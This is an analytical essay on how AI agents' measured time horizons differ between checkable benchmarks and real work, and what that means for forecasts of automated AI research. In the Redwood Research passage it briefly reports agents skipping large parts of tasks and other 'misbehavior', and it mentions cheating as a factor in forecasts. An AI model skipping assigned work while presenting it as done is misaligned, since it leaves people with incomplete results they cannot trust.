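Rapid progress on work that only people can grade is a more serious problem for the explanation. On the freelance projects in Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. The earlier conversion, which treats every project as 11.5 hours long, gives horizons of about 10 minutes and 7.6 hours. These would imply a doubling time of 2.3 months, shorter than METR's figure for checkable tasks. The first horizon is very unreliable because it rests on about six successes, and many early failures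 were corrupted or incomplete files. Once agents could produce complete files, they may have become able to do many projects at about the same time. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are not improving at hard-to-check work as a whole.

Training could explain progress on hard-to-check work in at least two ways. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks, such as using tools and correcting their own mistakes, may carry over to other work. Companies may also have found ways to train on work that programs can't grade, for example by using AI judges with written criteria. Progress on hard-to-check work should depend on how much it resembles the work that models train on in the first case, and on how good the judges are in the second.

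### Whether the tasks are too unrealistic

Critics of METR's chart cite this contrast as a reason to distrust it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark's design isn't good enough for the bellwether of AI progress it has become. In April 2026, Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI objected more narrowly that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. Longer tasks don't answer this objection if they are just as tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that work inside OpenAI and Google is far messier than the chart's tasks.

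METR accepts much of this description. On the page with its running figures, it calls its tasks "much 'cleaner'" than real economically valuable work. It also has a practical reason to keep tasks self-contained. If success depended on earlier conversations or a project's history, both the agents and the people hired to be timed on the tasks would be at a disadvantage that has little to do with skill.

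The dispute is therefore mostly about what researchers can learn from tidy tasks. David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper, discussed this in an interview on episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), which distinguishes realistic tasks from tasks that mimic the important features of real work. On this view, an invented debugging task can be useful even if no company would need the repaired program, as long as each repair exposes a new problem, as in real debugging. A task copied from a real company could be less useful if the copy left out the hard part, such as getting two departments to agree.

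This is a good defense of the chart as a measure of long, well-specified technical work. It is less convincing for work in general, because someone has to know which features matter, and few of METR's tasks have the features that critics say are missing. No task had more than half of the 16 features used to score messiness. METR's judgment tasks are an attempt to add some of the missing features. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America from MIT Technology Review's coverage, welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

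### What else differs between the two kinds of task

How easily a task can be checked could affect an agent's success at three points. A company can use an automatic check as a reward during training. An agent can use one while it works, as in the speedrun, where it can time each version of its code and keep the fastest. An evaluator can use one to grade the result, but may then miss faults that a person would notice. The completion criterion concerns only the grading, so an agent that does badly at designing evaluations might do just as badly if someone invented a perfect automated grader for its designs.

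Hard-to-check tasks also tend to need different knowledge and more context, and people have more trouble estimating how long they take. A bug is fixed when the program works, but a researcher could spend a day or a month designing an evaluation. The time needed depends on how good the result has to be, so people with different standards will give different estimates for the same instructions.

Errors in estimating task length could make judgment tasks seem much harder for AI than software tasks of equal length, even if the agent's success depends on true length in the same way for both. An agent with a 10-hour horizon and b = 0.86 succeeds on 64% of five-hour tasks but only 36% of 20-hour tasks. If an evaluator estimates that a set of 20-hour judgment tasks takes five hours each, the agent will seem much worse at them than at software tasks that really take five hours. An error this large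 is plausible, since METR expects a fifth of its researchers' guesses to be off by more than a factor of four.

Researchers could separate some of these effects by changing one thing at a time. They could give an agent the same software task twice, once with a program that scores its work in progress and once without, and have the same reviewers grade both results. The difference in grades would show how much the agent depends on feedback. Grading both results with tests as well would show how much the completion criterion matters. Outsiders would find it harder to isolate the effect of training, because only a developer can train two copies of a model on different mixes of checkable and uncheckable work and compare them on both kinds.

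## Success rates recorded in real use

In the comparisons so far, researchers chose the tasks for the agents. AI companies also have records of tasks their own staff gave to agents because they needed the work done. Some of these requests are vague, some depend on a code base that only insiders know, and some turn out to be much harder than expected. In 2026, OpenAI published success rates from such records, and the writer Ramez Naam used them to argue that time horizons based on benchmarks are dozens of times too long for real work.

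### From logs to a time horizon

An analyst can estimate a time horizon from thousands of logged requests, such as a researcher asking an agent why a training run has slowed down. The analyst first has to identify where each task begins and ends in the logs, then estimate how long a skilled person would have taken, since nobody did the task by hand. Next, the analyst judges from later events whether the agent succeeded. The researcher may have applied the proposed fix and seen the run speed up, or may have asked a colleague the same question an hour later. Finally, the analyst records whether the researcher stepped in, for instance to tell the agent that it was reading the wrong file. Success rates for several ranges of human time are then enough to fit METR's curve.

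Each step involves choices that do not arise with a benchmark. If an agent fails in three conversations and solves the problem in a fourth, its success rate is 25% when each conversation counts as a task and 100% when all four count as one task.

### OpenAI's reports of September and November 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers the work coding agents did for OpenAI's research organisation between January and July. An AI agent classified the outcomes. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need and counted only those whose outcomes it could determine. Its charts leave out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

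Success rates generally rose at every level of difficulty, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. These hours are estimates of how long the tasks would take a person, although Fortune (2026) describes them as the time agents took.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the rates in either direction. The uncertain cases could be mostly successes, since a satisfied researcher may take the code and say nothing, while an annoyed one writes back to complain. They could also be mostly attempts that researchers quietly abandoned. If an agent succeeds in 46% of the classified tasks and a fifth of all tasks have no clear outcome, its true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

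OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), its headline figures use a stricter criterion, counting only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

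Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", problems that a success rate may not capture.

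The two criteria can give very different impressions of the same agents. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true because the "research intern" goal allows human help.

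### The horizon these rates imply

Two success rates are enough to fit METR's curve, but only roughly. The table uses each range's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, as the length of every task in that range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope b of the fitted curve | 1.0 | 0.66 |
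| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is close to the 4.3-month doubling time in Time Horizon 1.1, though the horizon is much shorter than the one there. The 80% horizon hardly grew.

The 80% figures are much less reliable, because both success rates are far below 80% and the curve must extend to tasks far shorter than two hours. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. At 38%, it would be under 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.3 hours either way. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would determine the 80% horizon, if researchers delegate enough of these tasks instead of doing them by hand.

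### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Naam compared the task lengths at which agents reach 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths that benchmarks would predict. Because METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, Naam derived the predicted lengths from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. To make such a conversion, an analyst takes models that have both an ECI score and a METR time horizon, fits a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon, and uses that line to assign horizons to newer models that have only a score.

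The results are below, along with Naam's comparison to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025 in which AI progress speeds up sharply.

| Source of the predicted 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, matched to the model | 33 | 41 |
| ECI conversion, best models on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |

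Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI horizon is close to the 16 minutes from the two published ranges, so Naam's figure is a fair reading of OpenAI's data. It is also slightly below the 80% horizon of 15 minutes that METR first reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. If the same internal horizons underlie the first row, the matched predictions are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

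Naam takes Google's data from the company's publications on Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's own research from end to end, and that some parts of that research are becoming automated while people remain involved. Both findings are consistent with a short internal horizon, but they describe the pace of research, which also depends on things like computing power. They can't confirm a figure as specific as 9 minutes.

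A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The ratio would be smaller at 50% success. On a curve with b = 0.86, a model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours has a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, which is 15 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. The ratio grows as the required success rate rises because the real-use curve is flatter than METR's.

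### The index, Anthropic's lead and impossible tasks

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the ECI may not be the right measure. In the conversion, an error of a few points in a model's score multiplies the error in its horizon. If every four points went with a doubling, a score eight points too high would make the horizon four times too long. The conversion also extends beyond the data that supports it. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, but the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take about 30 hours.

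Scores for Claude Mythos give some idea of how much the choice of index can matter. Anthropic's own version of the index uses a different and probably larger set of benchmarks. A discussion on Benjamin Todd's blog puts Claude Mythos about six months ahead of the previous model on that version, although only 2.2 months had passed. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites an earlier chart by Naam that converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and shows the same model close to the trend. The two readings differ by about four months of progress, or roughly one doubling. An error that large would halve a ratio of 33 to about 16 or double it to 66, so disagreements of this kind can't account for most of the gap.

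Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which would make predictions based on the best models too high for the other two companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress on the index had roughly doubled since October 2025. This is a good objection to the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models available, but it does not apply to the ratios of 33 and 41, which use predictions matched to the models in the internal data. About a factor of four in the larger ratios therefore comes from comparing one company's agents with another company's benchmark scores.

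Anthropic's published figures don't show whether its agents also do better on its own staff's work. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The figure is a share of all the work, weighted by human time and based partly on Claude's own ratings. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of tasks that Claude tried and failed to lead.

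The last of the three objections is that some tasks may be impossible. Researchers may ask for an experiment that the available data can't support, or for the cause of a problem that has already disappeared. No person could complete these tasks either, and METR tries to keep them out of its collection. The table shows how OpenAI's October figures would change if a given share of tasks in both ranges were impossible and the analyst removed them.

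| Share of delegated tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1 hour 18 minutes |

Impossible tasks could thus account for a factor of two to five, but they can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Even if every failed shorter task was impossible, which would be 54% of the shorter tasks, agents would have succeeded on only 76% of the possible four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their 80% horizon would still be below six hours. This six-hour limit would be higher if impossible requests were more common among longer tasks, which seems likely because longer projects depend on more assumptions that could turn out to be false.

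### Human help and human time

The rule about human help may matter more than any of these objections. OpenAI's September report suggests that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human help. If exactly half did in October, the 35% unassisted success rate would rise to 70% when successes with help also count. On a curve with b = 0.86, a 35% success rate at 5.7 hours gives an 80% horizon of 33 minutes, and a 70% rate gives a horizon of three hours. The matched prediction of 6.6 hours is about twice the latter. The calculation is rough, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports and the share of tasks with help may have fallen.

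Counting every success with help would also be too generous, because benchmark agents get none. A fair comparison would exclude successes in which a researcher corrected the agent's work, such as by pointing out an error in its code, but count those in which the researcher only clarified the task, such as by saying which data set to use. A benchmark task would have included that information from the start. METR writes complete instructions and revises those that confuse people, so benchmark agents seldom need to ask what the user wants.

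The estimated human times are similarly ambiguous, since "a human" in OpenAI's reports could mean the researcher who made the request or a skilled outsider. METR measures how long outsiders take, and on issues from its own code base they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect insiders' speed, an internal horizon of 12 minutes corresponds to 1 to 3.6 hours in METR's units.

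Random errors in the estimates have a smaller effect. They put some short tasks in the long ranges and some long tasks in the short ones, which flattens the curve. If these errors were as large as those METR expects in its own researchers' guesses, they would lower b from 0.86 to about 0.74 and shorten the 80% horizon by about a fifth.

Differences in help and human time could together explain most or all of the 33-fold gap, even if agents work equally well in both settings. But agents may also do worse in real use, since Kwa and colleagues found that they do worse on messier tasks, and much of a researcher's work is messier than anything in METR's collection. Naam is right that a company can't read a benchmark horizon of several hours as the length of task its staff can hand to an agent and leave unsupervised. But the two horizons count success and human time differently, so the ratio of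 33 doesn't measure how far benchmarks overstate ability.

### How changing delegation affects the trend

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The main difficulty with this argument is that researchers kept changing what they asked agents to do.

A change in the mix of tasks can raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents. Suppose a team delegates only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing serving code, and its agents succeed at OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%. Both news accounts note that OpenAI gave the same warning about its own figures. Estimating how long tasks take does not solve this problem, because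 a four-hour monitoring task can be much easier for an agent than a four-hour coding task.

As people come to trust agents, they may give them harder tasks, which can lower the recorded success rate. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by the value of the agents' computation at list prices. People outside the company are also giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, looked at individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who had submitted at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A researcher who used to break a project into clear steps may now hand over the whole project with one sentence of instructions. Agents could then get better at every kind of task while their success rate at each task length stayed the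 same.

OpenAI could separate these effects by rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model, after restoring the code and data to their earlier state. This would be close to a benchmark drawn from real work. The sample would still reflect what researchers thought worth delegating at the time, but it would be the same for every model.

### Merge rates in live software projects

Open-source projects offer a public record of delegated work, because anyone can see which pull requests they merged. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected about 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents from 61,000 code bases. The agents worked faster than people and their changes were structurally simpler, but projects accepted those changes less often. Using an agent, one developer submitted as many pull requests in three days as in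 the previous three years.

A smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025), followed 567 pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's Claude Code in 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, about twice the 40% rate at which METR's maintainers accepted benchmark work that had passed the tests. But only 54.9% of the merged pull requests, or 46% of the total, went in without further changes. The other merged ones needed revisions such as bug fixes, documentation and changes to meet the project's standards.

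A live merge rate measures something different from a benchmark pass rate. On a benchmark, the agent has to attempt every task, and its first result counts. In a live project, a developer picks tasks that suit the agent, such as tidying code or writing tests, discards bad attempts before anyone else sees them, and repairs others. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, and the developer discards 40 and submits 60. The project merges 50 of those, 23 of them after revisions. The merge rate is 83%, but only 27 of the 100 attempts entered the project as submitted, and the developer may have repaired some of those before submitting them.

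Live merge rates can also understate quality. Projects leave good changes unmerged when someone else has fixed the problem, the maintainers have no time, or they do not want the feature. Many code bases belong to one person, who can merge an agent's work without showing it to anyone, so a merge there is much weaker evidence of quality than a merge into a library with strict reviewers. Estimating a time horizon would require the abandoned attempts and an estimate of human time for each task, and the public record of a pull request contains neither.

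After merging a change, a project may also revert it, which means undoing it completely, or rewrite parts of it. A revert is good evidence of a problem, but maintainers often repair faulty code instead of removing it, and they can only react to faults they notice. Rewriting is more common and harder to interpret, since people also rewrite good code when a project grows. A fair comparison would follow similarly sized changes by agents and by people in the same projects for the same length of time.

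Such a comparison needs a lot of data because reverts are rare. If projects reverted 3% of agents' changes and 2% of people's, an analyst would need about 3,800 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That difference would matter to a maintainer, who would have 50% more failures to deal with. It would barely change a 50% time horizon, because only one more merged change in a hundred would count as a failure.

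### Time spent on review and repair

Success rates and merge rates don't include the work people do to get a usable result. Suppose a researcher needs three hours to do a task by hand and 20 minutes to check an agent's attempt, and does the task by hand if the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher spends just under two hours per task on average, which is about 1.5 times as fast as working alone. With an 80% success rate, the researcher is about 3.2 times as fast. If checking takes 90 minutes, an agent with a 46% success rate makes the researcher slightly slower.

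METR's first developer productivity trial shows how time spent reviewing, fixing and discarding AI output can cancel the time it saves. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did in their own open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The method is still useful because it measured how long people took to produce work they were satisfied with, including time spent on attempts they discarded.

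By February 2026, METR had trouble repeating the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they had spent on each task. Both habits complicate estimates of review and repair time. If a developer checks one agent's work while two others are running, the time from the start of a task to its end no longer measures the human effort it took.

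METR has since tried a design that avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task and counting only active human time. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Those hours include time spent reading and correcting the models' work. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures only the gain from one model to the next, and it used a task that a program can score by timing the script.

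## What the choice of criterion does to capability forecasts

Many forecasters use time horizons to estimate when AI will gain a new ability, such as automating AI research. They choose a time horizon that would indicate the ability, extend METR's trend line to that horizon, and add time if they expect real work to be harder for agents than benchmark tasks. The completion criterion affects both the trend they extend and the delay they add.

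In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, describes an extrapolation in which time horizons keep doubling every six to seven months and reach one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. That date assumes a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's, scored by METR's rules. Companies may still be unable to hand month-long projects to agents in 2030, because some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the work agents take over, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each intervention will take a person longer.

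Forecasters can choose a more demanding target than 50% success. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt asked when agents would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability. He thought this was unlikely by the start of 2028, and that even then full automation of AI research would probably take longer than his forecast allowed. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every seven months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by about 16 months.

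The difference between benchmarks and real work adds a further delay to a forecast only if the forecast's target uses a stricter criterion than the trend. A forecast of when agents will pass hidden tests on one-month tasks needs no added delay, but a forecast of when a company could do without its programmers does, because the company needs code that it can use.

### The AI Futures Project's model

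The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's model, each forecaster judges what 80% time horizon an AI would need for this, and the model estimates when AI will reach that horizon.

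In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These changes and newer data moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

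Neither this update nor the next one, in August, includes a separate number for the difference between benchmarks and real work, so the required horizon has to account for it. For example, one forecaster may think that the job needs a two-month horizon on real work and that benchmarks make horizons look six times longer, and would therefore require a one-year horizon on the benchmark. Another may think that the job needs a full year and that there is no gap. Both would enter one year, and a reader who then added a delay for the gap would count it twice in the first forecast.

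The length of the delay also depends on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Kwa sees a good argument that this will eventually happen, because an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for this, and Kwa notes that changing it can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

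A simplified calculation shows how this affects the gap. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour, its first doubling takes four months, and the target is one working year of 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach the target | Extra time for a sixfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 27 months | 3 months |
| The same time | 44 months | 10 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 74 months | 32 months |

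A sixfold gap in time horizon adds little time to a forecast if doublings speed up, because agents close the gap at the end, when progress is fastest. If doublings slow down, the same gap adds more than two and a half years.

Other assumptions can matter more than the gap. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier models for *AI 2027*. A significant reason was that it assumed less acceleration of AI research before coding was fully automated.

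### Forecasts without a required horizon

In April, the AI Futures Project still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They objected to METR's trend that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

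Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. A good measurement of uplift already includes the time people spend checking and repairing an agent's work, so it needs no separate correction for the gap. But the starting value is uncertain. If uplift was 1.5, the forecast date is five months later, and if it was 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date is almost two years later.

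Estimates of uplift often come from staff surveys, which can be unreliable. In its May review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. An engineer who feels four times faster may be counting the code an agent wrote but not the hours colleagues spent correcting it.

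The group's next forecast relied even less on time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup.

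Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main published measurement is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The forecast therefore still depends on what benchmark graders accept.

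Kwa also avoids time horizons in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He suspects they are too poorly defined to show whether growth will speed up. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and predicts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate. If AI does the automated tasks much faster than people and people do the rest, research labor speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Kwa assumes f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times.

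The model does not include a value for the gap, but f depends on what counts as an automated task. Suppose agents can pass tests on half of all research tasks, but researchers could use the results without further work on only a quarter. In the model, f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows. Raising f from 25% to 50% takes 5 to 100 times as much effective compute, depending on how steep the curve is. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, that would take 8 to 22 months. The full model would give a somewhat different delay, because automation also affects how fast the algorithms improve.

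Kwa mentions, only as a possible refinement, that forecasters who use time horizons to estimate how quickly automation rises with capability could adjust them for the gap between benchmarks and real work. A constant gap would shift the S-shaped automation curve to a higher level of effective compute, while a widening gap would also make the curve less steep. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the steepness has one of the largest effects on the predicted date.

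### Delays from a constant gap and a widening one

If the ratio between the time horizons under two criteria stays constant, the delay in months is the number of doublings needed to close the gap multiplied by the doubling time in months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times shorter when judged by METR's maintainers, a gap of 2.6 doublings. The table also includes a 2.5-fold gap, the middle of an estimated range for AI companies' internal tasks discussed below, and Naam's 33-fold gap, which applies to 80% horizons.

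| Ratio between the horizons | Doublings | Delay at a 7-month doubling time | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 6 | 2.6 | 18 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 33 | 5.0 | 35 months | 22 months | 18 months |

Kwa notes that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure. If the sixfold gap between criteria is constant, agents should reach today's benchmark horizons under the stricter criterion in less than a year. That delay would matter to anyone planning for 2027, but much less to someone forecasting whether AI will automate research before 2035.

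A slower trend under the stricter criterion would matter more, because the delay would grow with the target horizon. For example, agents might have a 12-hour horizon under tests, doubling every 3.6 months, and a two-hour horizon under review.

| Doubling time under review | Delay in reaching one working month | Delay in reaching one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months | 9 months |
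| 5 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 31 months | 43 months |

Current data do not show which row is right. METR's study with maintainers was consistent with both equal doubling times and very different ones. OpenAI's recorded success rates in real use imply a doubling time of about five months, but researchers kept changing what they delegated. Human-graded scores on freelance projects have risen faster than METR's trend.

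Even the effect of requiring 80% success is less clear for recent models. Discussing the first published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noticed that 80% horizons seemed to be returning to their earlier, slower growth while 50% horizons rose sharply. METR later corrected its curve fitting, which brought the two horizons closer together. METR expects horizons at success rates above 80% to follow a similar trend but has not measured them.

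### A delay or a failed extrapolation

Those who see the gap as a delay argue that agents are already improving at real work and that people are not yet getting the best out of them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap is not growing rapidly. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. Better prompts and scaffolding helped with this and fixed some other problems, though the models' misbehavior still seriously reduced productivity.

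Better prompting could close part of the gap without a new model, but probably not all of it. Redwood Research found that poor judgment was the main obstacle to automating small safety research projects, because the models made bad choices or mistook weak results for good ones. It expects judgment to improve more slowly than other agent skills. If so, the gap would widen for work that depends on judgment while shrinking for other tasks.

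Naam argues instead that horizons in real use grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, so forecasts based on benchmarks badly mislead about future progress as well as present ability. He urges forecasters to replace theory with data from inside AI companies, and criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI. His demand for data is sound, but nobody has yet published results for successive models on the same real requests. Until someone does, Naam's evidence justifies considering a slower trend alongside the benchmark trend, but not in place of it.

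The pace could also slow under every criterion. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that doubling times will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning. The post predates METR's November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues found no such slowdown on longer checkable tasks. If doubling times do return to seven months, a constant sixfold gap between criteria would mean a delay of 18 months instead of 9.

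Another view is that the looser criterion is the right one for forecasts of AI research, because a program can check much of that work, for example by testing whether new code runs faster and gives the same results. Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that on software tasks that need few new ideas and are easy and cheap to check, 50% horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. An agent can write its own tests for these tasks and improve its work until it passes them, so most of its mistakes do little lasting harm. In two trial projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low.

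A horizon 20 times longer brings a forecast date forward by 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. But Redwood Research thinks that not much current AI research consists of tasks that are easy to check. A program can easily check an optimised version of a precisely specified experiment, but not whether the experiment was worth running, and testing a change to a large training run can be very expensive. When Redwood Research gave agents a difficult research task with an easy check, the agents made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

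This limits the argument because, by Kwa's formula, research labor would speed up by a factor of only 1.4 if agents instantly did the 30% of research that was easiest to check and people still did the rest. A tenfold speedup requires automating 90% of the work. The looser criterion therefore suits forecasts of when agents will take over particular parts of research, but full automation also requires agents to do the parts that are hard to check.

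### Cotra's revised forecast

Allowing for stricter criteria moves forecasts later, but some forecasters have already been too cautious about the underlying trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, and if the long-run trend had continued, it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

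By early March, she considered the forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours and had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, four of them reliably. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the measurement was so uncertain. But she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

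Her March forecast was more than four times her January forecast, an increase almost large enough to offset a sixfold gap. Dividing the January forecast by six gives a horizon of four hours under review in December, while dividing the March forecast by six gives at least 17 hours. According to press accounts of METR's November update, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though METR measured it with a new set of tasks.

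Cotra also doubts that time horizons will remain meaningful for tasks of several weeks or more. Most year-long software projects can be divided among several people, unlike writing a single command. In the extreme case, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work through a project of any length, with some agents assigning pieces to others, so a forecaster would not need to wait for a one-year horizon. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no knowledge of the whole might take two months.

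The completion criterion would still matter in such a project. Six months of work is about 13 80-hour pieces. If each piece has a 90% chance of being good enough, independently of the others, all 13 are good enough in only a quarter of projects. Reviewers could send faulty pieces back, but only if they notice the faults. If the tests are weak, all 13 pieces could pass and the project could still not work as a whole.

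### What a forecaster should state

Two forecasts of "a one-month time horizon by 2028" can describe very different abilities. A forecaster should therefore state the completion criterion, the required success rate, how cheating is treated, and whose working time defines the length of a task. The table converts measured differences into months, using a doubling time of 4.3 months.

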